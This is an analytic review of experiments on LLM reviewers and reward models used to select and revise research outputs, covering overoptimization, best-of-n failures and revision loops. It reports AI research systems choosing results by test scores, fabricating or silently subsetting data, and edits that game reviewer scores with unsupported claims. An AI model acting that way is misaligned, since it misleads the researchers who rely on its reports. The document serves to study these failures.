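The three AI-generated papers that Yamada and colleagues submitted to a workshop provide a small test of the Automated Reviewer. With its usual prompt, it rated all three below main-conference standard, and the developers' own researchers agreed. With a prompt adapted to workshops, it passed only the paper that the workshop's reviewers had rated highly enough to accept. But people had chosen the three papers, so the test doesn't show whether the Automated Reviewer could have picked them out from the discarded drafts.

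## Experiments that vary the number of candidates or the size of the search

To test how reliably a reviewer scores the top candidates in a large pool, an experimenter needs a second measure of quality that played no part in the selection. The experimenter can then enlarge the pool, select the candidate with the highest reviewer score, and check whether the selected candidate's quality on the second measure also rises as the pool grows. The most thorough experiments of this kind use short answers to questions rather than research papers, and they score them with a reward model, which returns a number without a critique.

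### Selecting answers with a proxy score

People can't judge tens of thousands of answers, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of one "gold" reward model as true quality. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's preferences. A proxy then selected answers, and the gold model scored them. As selection by the proxies became stronger, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

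For best-of-n, they fitted the curve

gain in gold score = d · (α − β·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between selected and unselected answers. The coefficient α measures the early benefit of selection and β the damage from overoptimization. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance.

For example, suppose the gain peaks at 20 candidates and the divergence for a pool of n candidates is log n − (n − 1)/n.

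| Candidates (n) | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 20 | 100% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 10,000 | about 0 |

Because the divergence grows so slowly, a developer who uses five times too many candidates loses only about a tenth of the gain, while one who uses 500 times too many loses all of it. Using too many candidates did much more harm in the earlier example with a rare flaw. A smooth curve like this one may therefore understate the risk when a scorer strongly rewards one particular mistake.

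Gao and colleagues found that α and β change smoothly with the size of the proxy, which allowed them to predict gold scores. Larger answer-writing models gave better answers and gained less from selection, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same, and the gold score peaked at about the same divergence. If this carries over to research systems, a stronger writing model will not by itself make it safe to select from a larger pool.

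The same study also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which changes the writer's weights. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less overoptimization. Divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing selection methods.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with larger models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were trained from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The paper's formula also accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on, and it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Overoptimization seems regular enough to predict in this setting, provided that the developer can measure the gold score.

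### When the curve does not peak

In the first of two experiments accompanying their theorem, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They set each summary's proxy score equal to its true score up to a cut-off, above which better summaries got lower proxy scores. For pools of up to 1,000 summaries, they measured how often the selected summary beat a random one by at least 10% on the true score. This rate rose and then fell as the pool grew, which was inevitable because the researchers had built the fault into the scorer. The experiment does show that a small amount of corruption can matter, since with only the top 5% of summaries affected, best-of-n was clearly worse at about 50 candidates than a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring summary.

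In the second experiment, the errors came from the scorers themselves. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy models on the preferences of a gold model that had learned from human preferences. They used four amounts of training data, with either correct labels or 25% label noise, and repeated each combination with four random seeds. The proxies then selected from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

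The proxies all had the same design and 44 million parameters, but the gold score changed with pool size in different ways. In some runs it peaked and then fell, and in others it fell from the start. In a few it fell or stayed level in small and medium pools and then rose in large ones. Label noise and smaller training sets made the peak and fall more pronounced, but some proxies trained on larger sets still lowered the gold score immediately. A developer could not have predicted the right pool size from the proxy's design.

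A weakness of both studies is that the gold score comes from a model and the proxy was trained on that model's output. An LLM reviewer is not trained on the output of a perfect judge of research, so its errors may be larger than the proxy's or of a different kind.

### Selecting for correct answers

Experiments on problems with known answers don't need a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write up to 512 answers to each problem. A reward model picked one, and the researchers checked whether it was right.

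| Problems | Highest accuracy at any pool size | Accuracy with 512 candidates | Share of peak accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 10% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 26% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 90% |

The peaks are slightly too high because each is the best of several noisy measurements. With margins of about one percentage point, this bias can't explain the losses on GSM8K or BBH-Hard.

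On BBH-Hard, the reward model ended up almost always choosing wrong answers, although many right ones were available. With 512 candidates, a rule that ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer was still right 22.1% of the time. Yu, Wu and Block attribute the reward model's decline to the fact that the winning answers in a large pool tend to be unusual and unlike those it was trained on. These answers may score well because of formatting or other surface features.

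Gui and colleagues got a more reassuring result. They generated 256 answers per problem for GSM8K and MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used four reward models to select among them. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves, one for each reward model on each dataset, showed a statistically supported fall.

The only clear failure came when the researchers removed the question. Accuracy on MATH-500 with the reward model Tulu-3 8B then peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64, and by 256 it had dropped by 6.0 percentage points. Accuracy with Tulu did not clearly fall when the researchers hid the question's content but kept its place in the conversation, or when they supplied the wrong question. The change in input format, rather than the missing content, may therefore have caused much of the damage. Changing how a system presents a paper to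 an AI reviewer could likewise alter how many candidates the reviewer can safely choose from.

They then used a public collection with 32 answers per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. In 59 of these, the answers in the top eighth of scores were no worse than average. The six exceptions all came from MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and fell 5.9 points by 32 candidates. With three others, it declined from the second candidate onwards, losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of those three, Nemotron-340B, has 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model can fail too.

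These failures matter for automated research because much of it depends on code. But MBPP+ problems call for short programs, and Gui and colleagues did not establish why incorrect programs scored so well. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs.

Gui and colleagues also tried to predict where limiting the pool size would help, using half of the data to predict and the other half to check. A measure of quality at the top of the ranking predicted this almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ordinary ranking accuracy did nearly as well, at 0.972. In these pools, then, a developer could usually have used average accuracy to detect a scorer that failed at the top. However, pools of 32 are too small to reveal rare faults.

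The two studies disagree about GSM8K. Yu, Wu and Block saw accuracy rise and then fall as the number of candidates grew, with three reward models, while Gui and colleagues found no supported fall with any of their four. The studies used different writers and reward models, and one went to 512 candidates while the other stopped at 256. Overoptimization therefore depends on the writer, the scorer and the task, and it does not begin at the same candidate count in every case.

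These experiments show that a scorer can be useful in a small pool and harmful in a large one, but none of them used research papers, so they don't show at what pool size a scorer becomes harmful for papers. Papers are harder to score than short answers, which are right or wrong, or at least easy to score as a whole. A paper can have a sound experiment and an exaggerated conclusion, and its worst flaw may be in code that the manuscript doesn't show.

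### Ranking research ideas by the thousand

Ranking research ideas is closer to how automated research would use an AI reviewer. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model generate 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in natural language processing. After they removed near-duplicates, about 200 ideas per topic (5%) remained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then ranked these by comparing them in pairs. In a trial on conference submissions, it had picked the better of two papers about 71% of the time.

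Expert reviewers rated the 49 ideas the model ranked highest as more novel than ideas written by human researchers. But the selection depended heavily on the ranker. When one of the study's researchers reranked the ideas by hand, only 17 of his 49 picks matched the model's.

A follow-up by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether the ideas worked. The researchers randomly assigned ideas to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the result. Blind reviewers then scored the papers. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more between the idea stage and the finished paper than scores for human ideas did, on every measure, including novelty and overall quality.

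A model ranked the ideas, but people gave the scores that fell. Selection can therefore have contributed to the fall only if the model and the human readers overrated the same ideas, for example because both liked proposals that sounded ambitious. The fall would then be partly an optimizer's curse, with the ranker picking overrated ideas and the experiments showing that they were overrated.

A rough calculation bounds the size of this effect. The top 7 of 200 ideas would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on the ranker's scale. Suppose human scores for ideas have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Selection would then raise the winners' human scores by about 0.3 points if the correlation between human and ranker scores is 0.1, and by about 1 point if it is 0.3. Some of that rise would reflect real quality and would remain after the experiments. Selection could therefore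 explain a modest part of the drop, or a larger part if the ranker's scores correlated more strongly with those of the human readers.

Most of the other explanations don't involve selection. A weak baseline or an unworkable step can go unnoticed in a two-page idea, and a model may write ideas with these flaws more often than an expert does. Comparing the model's ideas with the human ones doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two sets differ in who wrote them as well as in how they were chosen. To isolate it, experts would also have to carry out a random sample of the model's ideas from before the ranking.

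### More search nodes in The AI Scientist

Yamada and colleagues gave the template-free version of The AI Scientist different numbers of experiment nodes on two image datasets and scored the whole papers it produced. They found that larger node budgets led to better papers, and they take this as evidence that the system will improve as computing gets cheaper.

The scores came from the paper's own Automated Reviewer. It did not steer the search, so it counts as a held-out reviewer, and its scores avoid the most direct kind of inflation, which comes from selecting candidates on the same scores used to evaluate them. But it reads only the manuscript, so it would probably score a lucky result as highly as a real one.

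A larger search finds more lucky results. Suppose twelve variants of an experiment are equally good, and their accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best will beat the average by about 1.6 points through luck alone, or by about 1.9 points with 24 variants. The system's repeat runs with new random seeds may expose some of this luck before it writes the paper, if the draft reports them.

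More nodes also let the system fix more bugs and run more ablations, both of which can improve a paper. The rising scores could come from this extra work, better choices, luck or some mixture. Running the same number of nodes but choosing at random among the working ones would help separate these causes, because it would keep the extra work and remove the selection. Having people check the code behind papers from small and large budgets would also help.

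### Choosing results after seeing the test scores

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) shows more directly what these systems select for. Its controlled experiment tested Agent Laboratory and the template-free AI Scientist on an invented task, so that neither system could know it from its training data. The task was to classify sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

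Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train on the first, compare versions of a method on the second (the validation set), and use the third (the test set) once, to measure the version they chose. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score is too high for the same reason a winning draft's review score is too high.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems' own selection steps make this mistake. They chose five candidates from each research project's logs that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and included each candidate's plan, code and results. They then made a second version of each set, changed only by reversing the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score and vice versa. A selector that ignores test scores would make the same choices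 in both versions.

The table shows how often each system chose each candidate, over 200 trials per column.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist, original | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
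| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both selectors responded to the test scores. The AI Scientist never chose the fifth candidate in the original sets, but chose it about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory responded less strongly. It scores each candidate separately, whereas The AI Scientist compares all five at once, which may make a difference in test scores harder to overlook. The systems also run on different models, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

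The reversed sets are unnatural because a method that does well in validation and badly on the test set would make a careful researcher suspect a bug, and avoiding that method could be reasonable. That would not justify reporting the winner's test score as if the test set had played no part in the choice. The 200 trials are ten repeats of each of 20 projects, so they carry less information than 200 separate projects would. The shift for The AI Scientist is still far too large to be explained by the small number of projects.

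The selector always had five candidates, so the experiment shows that the bias exists but not how it grows with the number of candidates. In a simple case, where every candidate has a true accuracy of 70% and their errors on the test questions are unrelated, the highest of five scores on a 500-question test will overstate the candidate's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the highest of fifty by 4.6. With 10,000 questions, as in this experiment, the figures are 0.5 and 1.0. The bias is therefore largest in systems that run many variants on small test sets.

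### Faulty runs with the highest accuracy

Another test by Luo and colleagues incidentally shows selection favouring flawed work. To check whether the systems use test data during training, they randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that did not train on the test data should then score not much above 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of The AI Scientist's 20 runs, the system used only part of the supplied data or made up a dataset, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

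Those five faulty runs had the highest reported accuracies of all 20, and three of them reported 100%. A selector that took the most accurate of five runs drawn from the 20 would pick a faulty one 81% of the time, compared with 25% for a run picked at random. With ten runs, it would do so 98% of the time. This is the rare-flaw mechanism in real output, although the flaw was not rare in this case.

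Some caution is needed because the 20 runs had different ceilings, although a faulty run also came first in three of the four groups with the same noise setting. The researchers may also have missed similar faults in runs with ordinary scores, since they were more likely to inspect runs with impossible ones. In Agent Laboratory, they found two such runs out of 20, and only one led its group.

The remaining two tests show that a system can choose badly without favouring good results. In one, the researchers gave each system a list of 20 benchmarks of varying difficulty and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist spread its choices fairly evenly, with 18% going to the easiest group, but that share rose to 47% when the list included the best previous score on each benchmark. In the other test, the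 researchers supplied two equally valid accuracy measures, and neither system consistently reported the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed them, and The AI Scientist often substituted a measure of its own.

A reviewer that sees only finished papers would struggle to correct for any of this, since it can't tell how the system chose its benchmarks or results.

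### What an auditor can see in the paper

Luo and colleagues measured this difficulty using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the auditor. For each of four problems, they collected 200 research projects, half of which had the problem. Some problems were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by altering code and logs. They told the auditor what to look for and gave it the paper alone in one condition and the paper, logs and code in the other.

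| Problem | Affected projects flagged, paper only | Clean projects flagged, paper only | Affected projects flagged, with logs and code | Clean projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection on test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

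With the paper alone, the auditor was right 51% of the time overall, no better than chance. With logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. When checking whether test data had been used in training, it flagged more clean projects than affected ones until it could read the code.

The last row is the most relevant to selection. A paper normally reports only the winning experiment, so a reader can't see the four that lost, but the logs contain all five. With the logs, the auditor caught more than twice the share of affected projects that it caught without them, with hardly any change in false alarms. It still missed a third of the affected projects, even though its instructions described what to look for.

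The result concerns one auditor model from 2025, and a stronger one might find more clues in the paper. But if a system would write the same manuscript after running one experiment as after running fifty and reporting the best, no reviewer could tell from the manuscript how many it ran.

The Automated Reviewer is given only the paper, as in the audit's paper-only condition, so its scores in the node-count result can't show whether a larger search budget led to more selection on test results.

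### The experiment on whole papers

There is less evidence on search depth than on candidate count. The mathematics experiments by Yu, Li and Wang varied how many solutions the search produced, but the number of steps in a solution depended largely on the problem. Search did worst on the harder problems, which may differ from the easier ones in more than solution length. A test of depth would hold the problems and the total number of reviews fixed and change only how often the verifier prunes.

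None of the studies described here varies the number of finished candidate papers and then checks the winners by a standard independent of manuscript reviews. Such an experiment would need one research system, one LLM reviewer and a set of research questions. The system would write 64 papers on each question, without any selection between them, and keep all its logs. The reviewer would score every paper. The experimenters could also find winners for smaller pools by drawing 4 or 16 of the 64 papers at random and taking the highest-scoring one.

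People who did not know the scores would then check the code and results of the winning papers and of one randomly chosen paper per question, and judge the value of each paper. This would measure score inflation, the share of flawed papers and actual quality separately, so that a rise in one would not be mistaken for a rise in another.

With 60 questions, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in seriously flawed papers from 10% to 30%. It would need 3,840 papers, which would cost about $58,000 at the $15 per paper reported for The AI Scientist. Checking a random paper and the winners from pools of 4, 16 and 64 for each question would take at most 240 expert audits. The audits are probably a bigger obstacle to running the experiment than the computing.

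Researchers could run a smaller version with the 117 existing papers from ResearchArena, which include three by each agent on each topic. They could compare the highest-scoring paper in each set of three with a random one from the same set. If scores are roughly normal, picking the best of three raises the score by only about 0.85 standard deviations on average. This comparison would test the method, but selection this weak might well miss an effect that appears only in large pools.

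## Experiments on repeated review and revision

A revision loop increases search depth rather than the number of candidates. A draft's score can rise over several rounds because the research improved, because the text suits the reviewer better, or because one of several noisy reviews came out high. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by re-scoring unedited drafts, using a held-out reviewer, or asking people to judge the versions. No published experiment described here uses all three checks.

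### Five rounds with real experiments

In the most realistic test, Vats and colleagues took 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers with public code and had AppliedScientist revise each paper's code, experiments and text five times. The revising agent keeps all its earlier drafts and results and sees its last version's score. The guiding reviewer sees only the new manuscript and related literature, not earlier drafts or scores. Revising one paper takes about nine hours on one GPU and costs about $65.

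The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the conference's original human reviews guided the first revision and the AI reviewer guided the other four. In the second, the AI reviewer guided all five. In the third, a control, the agent worked from a fixed prompt and saw no reviews.

The guiding reviewer's scores rose much more when the agent received that reviewer's feedback than when it didn't, and the two conditions with feedback ended at nearly the same score. The agent had the same tools in every condition, so the feedback probably caused the larger gains. But a reviewer's advice should raise that reviewer's own scores the most, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the papers became better.

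One published review, apparently of a revised manuscript, illustrates the work involved. The paper studies backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a model's training data. It corrects its earlier measurements because the trigger covers 10% of the image, which alone lowers an untouched model's output quality by 22% to 42%. It also presents a detector for such attacks with a perfect score, but on a test of only 15 cases. The reviewer praised the correction, objected to the test's size and gave the paper 6 out of 10.

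Revision fixed weaknesses in execution far more often than weaknesses in the idea. Vats and colleagues count 128 of 150 execution weaknesses (85%) as resolved, but only 2 of the 18 weaknesses in novelty or significance. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's rules. The agent had to keep the paper's central contribution, and it recorded a criticism as unresolved if only replacing that contribution would address it.

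The surviving objections to ideas were mostly well founded. In 14 of 17 cases, the reviewer had cited specific earlier work. Vats and colleagues looked up all 23 cited papers and judged that they supported the objections, though in two cases the reviewer had cited an earlier version of the paper under review. When Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers, it attributed 48% of the rejections to execution alone. For the rest, this kind of loop would leave at least one reason for rejection mostly unaddressed.

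### The best of five revisions

The main result compares each paper's original version with its best revision. Under the guiding reviewer, the average score rises from 5.37 to 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. But the original had only one review, while the revised paper had five chances to get a high score, so this comparison would show a gain even if the revisions changed nothing.

If review noise is normally distributed, the highest of five scores for an unchanged paper exceeds the paper's mean score by 1.16 standard deviations on average. Noise with a standard deviation of one point would produce the entire gain of 1.16 points, and noise of half a point would produce 0.58. At the noise levels that Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured in six AI reviewers, noise alone would produce a gain of 0.56 to 1.44 points.

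Counts of papers above a threshold have the same problem. The guiding reviewer gave 12 of the 30 papers a score of 6 or higher at the start, and all 30 at their best revision. Suppose the papers were all equally good, so that each review had a 12 in 30 chance of giving a 6 or higher. If each paper were then reviewed five times without any changes, about 28 of the 30 would score 6 or higher at least once. The table repeats this calculation for other thresholds and for Stanford Reviewer, the held-out reviewer.

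| Reviewer and threshold | Papers at the threshold before revision | Expected from five reviews without any revision | Papers at the threshold at their best revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding reviewer, 6 or more | 12 | 28 | 30 |
| Guiding reviewer, 7 or more | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Stanford Reviewer, 5.75 or more | 8 | 24 | 25 |
| Stanford Reviewer, 6 or more | 3 | 12 | 19 |

The expected numbers are upper limits, because real papers differ in quality and fewer of them would pass a threshold through repeated reviews. Even so, noise alone could account for most of the apparent progress in the guiding reviewer's scores.

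Averages for each round would avoid the problem because they use one review of each version. Vats and colleagues plot these averages for all 30 papers and describe a steady rise, but they don't print the numbers. They do list the guiding reviewer's individual scores for ten randomly chosen papers, and the averages of those scores are below.

| Version | Average score of the ten papers |
|---|---|
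| Original | 5.3 |
| First revision | 5.0 |
| Second revision | 5.1 |
| Third revision | 5.8 |
| Fourth revision | 5.7 |
| Fifth revision | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

By the last round, these ten papers had gained half a point, while their best-revision gain was 1.3 points. With so few papers, the half-point gain has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so it could be zero. Their best-revision gain is slightly larger than the 1.16 points for the full set, so by the study's own measure they were not an unlucky sample.

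Of the 50 revisions of these papers, 19 raised the score, 17 lowered it and 14 left it unchanged. Fixing weaknesses did not reliably raise the score. One paper started and finished with a 7 despite having all nine of its execution weaknesses resolved, and another stayed at 5 with eight of ten resolved. A reviewer with no memory writes a new critique each time, so it can find new faults as fast as the agent fixes the old ones.

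Another flaw is that the published score curves for separate research fields start from the average score given by the conference's human reviewers, while every later point is an AI score. For the ten listed papers, the human average was 3.9, and the AI reviewer gave the same original versions 5.3. A curve drawn this way would rise by 1.4 points without any revision.

### What the held-out reviewer adds

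Stanford Reviewer scored every version from the condition that began with human reviews. Its average score rose from 5.50 for the originals to 6.15 for the best revisions. Vats and colleagues conclude that the revisions brought "genuine gains in paper quality rather than optimization towards a single reviewer".

The paper does not report which reviewer's scores determined the best revision, so the share of the 0.65-point gain that comes from noise is unknown. If Stanford Reviewer's own scores were used, noise with a standard deviation of 0.56 points would produce the whole gain. If the guiding reviewer's scores were used, Stanford Reviewer's noise did not affect the choice and so did not inflate the gain in its scores.

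The ten listed papers suggest that the guiding reviewer's scores determined which revision counted as best. Two of the papers have a lower Stanford score at their best revision than at the start. If Stanford Reviewer's scores had determined the best revision, all five revisions of both papers must have scored below the original, which is unlikely if revision generally helps. The gain of 0.65 is therefore probably a fair measure of how much higher Stanford Reviewer rated the revised papers.

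That rules out the simplest worry, that the agent had learned to please only one reviewer, but the two reviewers could still make the same errors. Both judge the manuscript, and the guiding reviewer is instructed to leave code auditing to others. If the agent added a buggy experiment and described the result well, both scores could rise.

Stanford Reviewer also did not score any papers from the control condition. Its scores might have risen just as much there, since the control agent could run new experiments too. In that case, the increase would be due to the extra work rather than the reviewer's guidance.

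Human reviewers could test the claim with only 180 reviews, three for each original and each final version of the 30 papers. If individual human scores for one paper vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, these reviews would measure the average gain to within about 0.4 points, which is enough to tell a gain of 0.65 from no gain. Until someone does this, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that revision with real experiments produces papers that a second AI reviewer also prefers.

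### Ten rounds of cosmetic edits

A loop that can change only the text gives a cleaner test of whether wording raises scores. Hatzel and colleagues put the 984 papers from their accuracy tests through ten rounds of review and editing, with Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. In the strictest setting, the editor could make only cosmetic changes. The same model also checked each edit and rejected any that broke the rules.

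This design avoids two of the problems with the AppliedScientist figures. Hatzel and colleagues compared the first score with the score after the tenth round, instead of picking the best round. They also rescored unedited papers to see how often scores change by chance.

| Setting | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, scored again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
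| Looser instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

The abstract reports that gaming the reviews raised the scores of 36% of papers. But 27% of papers got a higher score with no edits, so cosmetic editing added about nine percentage points. It also reduced the share of papers with falling scores by about six percentage points. The combined effect is statistically clear, but much smaller than a reader would infer from the 36% alone.

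Many unedited papers changed score because this reviewer's scores are unusually noisy. Hatzel and colleagues ran it three times on each paper with the prompt used in the loop, and the three scores were not all the same for 79% of papers, about twice the average for the models and prompts they tested this way.

Cosmetic edits raised scores by an average of about a fifth of the standard deviation of the score changes. If scores typically move by about half a point between reviews, ten rounds of editing would have raised them by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale.

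Rejected papers gained more than accepted ones. After cosmetic edits, scores rose for 42% of rejected papers and fell for 19%. When rejected papers were scored again without edits, scores rose for 26% and fell for 29%, so unluckily low first scores do not fully explain the gains. An earlier section showed that AI reviewers tend to overrate weak papers, and this result suggests that cosmetic editing can add to the problem.

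The setting that allowed fabrication did no better than cosmetic editing, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the invented material made the papers inconsistent, or that the model's safety training kept it from inventing bold results. Most edits in this setting added methods or experiments to the text that the loop could not run. The edited papers were still as likely to gain points as those with cosmetic edits, so the result is poor evidence that the reviewer catches fabrication.

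Neither people nor a second model reviewed the edited papers. Many of the cosmetic edits clarified or reorganised the text, and a human reader might agree that the papers had improved. The experiment shows that a reviewer's score can rise without new evidence, but not how much of the rise is score inflation.

### Why a single rewrite had a larger effect

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a stronger effect from much less editing. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the source text and an AI review of each of 60 ICLR papers and had it rewrite each paper once, for about $0.25 per paper. Across all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewers, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

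Noise can't explain this average. The papers were sampled at random, not chosen for low scores, and lucky and unlucky reviews should largely cancel over so many combinations. Relative to the length of each scale, 0.45 points out of ten equals 0.2 points on the five-point scale that Hatzel and colleagues used. By this rough comparison, one rewrite raised scores about twice as much as ten rounds of cosmetic edits.

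One likely reason is that the rewrites were not purely cosmetic. Hatzel and colleagues point out that the prompts did not restrict changes to style and may have encouraged deeper ones. When they removed the instructions that might encourage deeper changes and ran the edited prompts in their own loop, the effect almost disappeared. In this test, which is their setting with looser instructions, scores rose for 31% of papers and fell for 25%.

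Baumann and colleagues argue that the gains come mainly from style, because the rewritten papers contained more hedging and emphatic words. They concede that some edits changed more than style, and describe most of those as new interpretations that the experiments don't support. Such additions make a paper worse, so part of the gain may come from unsupported claims rather than polish.

The two experiments also used different models. GPT-5.4 raised scores more than GPT-5.1 did for every reviewer and prompt, so a more capable editor seems to have a larger effect. Hatzel and colleagues used a smaller open-weight model and checked its edits one by one. The experiments also drew on different conferences, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the editor and how much to the instructions.

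The rewriting also made the papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues compared abstracts and introductions across papers using the cosine similarity of their text embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529. In a research system, this could make selection harder, because a reviewer has fewer differences to judge by when rewriting has moved every draft towards the same style.

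### Revising only the papers that failed

In the simulation in *LLM-REVal*, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed papers and DeepSeek-V3 revised those that averaged less than 6 out of 10. The cycle continued until every paper had passed, up to a maximum of five revisions. After one revision, the average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 LLM-written ones.

Because only low-scoring papers entered the loop, some of this rise would probably have happened on a second reading without any revision. At most, this effect would return rejected papers on average to the published mean of their whole group (5.94 for human-written papers and 6.21 for LLM-written ones), which would happen if the scores were pure noise.

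| | Rise after one revision | Rise without revision if half of the score variance is noise | Rise without revision if all of it is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written papers | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| LLM-written papers | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

On average, unlucky first reviews can't explain the whole rise for human-written papers, but they could explain most or all of it for LLM-written ones. Rescoring the rejected papers without revising them, as Hatzel and colleagues did, would have shown how much of the rise came from unlucky first reviews.

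Polishing may account for much of the rest. In a separate test, the researchers had an LLM rephrase 40% of the text in human-written papers without changing the content. The average score rose by 0.25 points, from 5.69 to 5.94, compared with 0.36 points for a full revision guided by reviews.

All the LLM-written papers had passed by the third round, after at most two revisions. The average failing paper was only 0.21 points below the threshold, so a small rise was enough. After five revisions, 5% of the human-written papers still had not passed. Many of the low-scoring papers dealt with topics such as bias, risk and the limitations of models. Human reviewers had given middling scores to the papers that never passed, and ICLR had accepted one of them. Repeated revision could not overcome what seems to be a persistent bias against such topics in the AI review.

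Human annotators checked part of this loop for 22 LLM-written papers. For each criticism in the first review, they compared the relevant passages before and after revision. They set aside 56 criticisms that no edit to the text could have resolved, and found improvement on 81 of the other 174. *LLM-REVal* treats this as support for the higher scores.

The check shows that the revisions often did what the reviewer had asked. But annotators compared passages rather than whole papers, so a revision that fixed one paragraph and introduced an unsupported claim in another could still count as an improvement. The research agent had also predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so describing those results more clearly may make a paper easier to read without adding evidence for them.

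### Which scores rise fastest

An overall score doesn't show what has changed in a paper. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an economics research system that gives each draft several separate scores. A person chooses the research question and decides whether to publish. Between those decisions, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse survey data, write the paper, review it and run any further analyses the reviewer requests. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the 12 runs that finished.

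| Criterion | First draft | Second draft | Final draft | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| Identification | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Data quality | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Policy relevance | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Novelty | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Overall | 4.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 1.5 |

Identification means how well a study's design separates cause from correlation. Clarity rose most and novelty least, much as AppliedScientist fixed the execution of papers but not their ideas. The overall score rose more than the average of the five criteria. Both were 4.8 for the first draft, but by the final draft the average was 5.9 and the overall score was 6.3. The reviewer may give clarity extra weight in the overall score.

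The reviewer often made substantial requests, asking for further robustness checks in 10 of the 12 runs and a clearer discussion of identification in 8. Carrying out the checks could improve a paper a great deal, but a clearer discussion might leave a weak design unchanged.

In one case study, the system wrote a paper on whether education narrows the gap between men's and women's occupations in rural China. The main analysis compared each person across survey years. Over three revisions, the system added analyses and explanations, the paper grew from 5,563 to 7,282 words, and its score for identification rose from 3.2 to 5.8. But adults rarely gain schooling between surveys, so the design has few informative cases, and revising the paper can't add any.

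Zhu and Wang acknowledge that one model both writes and reviews the papers, which makes the evaluation partly circular. The reviewer also determines when revision ends. If revision tends to end after a favourable review, final scores will be too high for the same reason that a best-revision score is. Without a re-scoring control or a held-out reviewer, the 1.5-point rise is weak evidence of how much the papers improved.

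### Human ratings at every round

The main evidence with human ratings at every round comes from a 2024 essay experiment by Pan and colleagues. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revised each of 23 college application essays five times and judged the results. Three paid annotators rated each version, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. By the last round, GPT-3.5's scores were well above the human ratings, while the gap was smaller with GPT-4.

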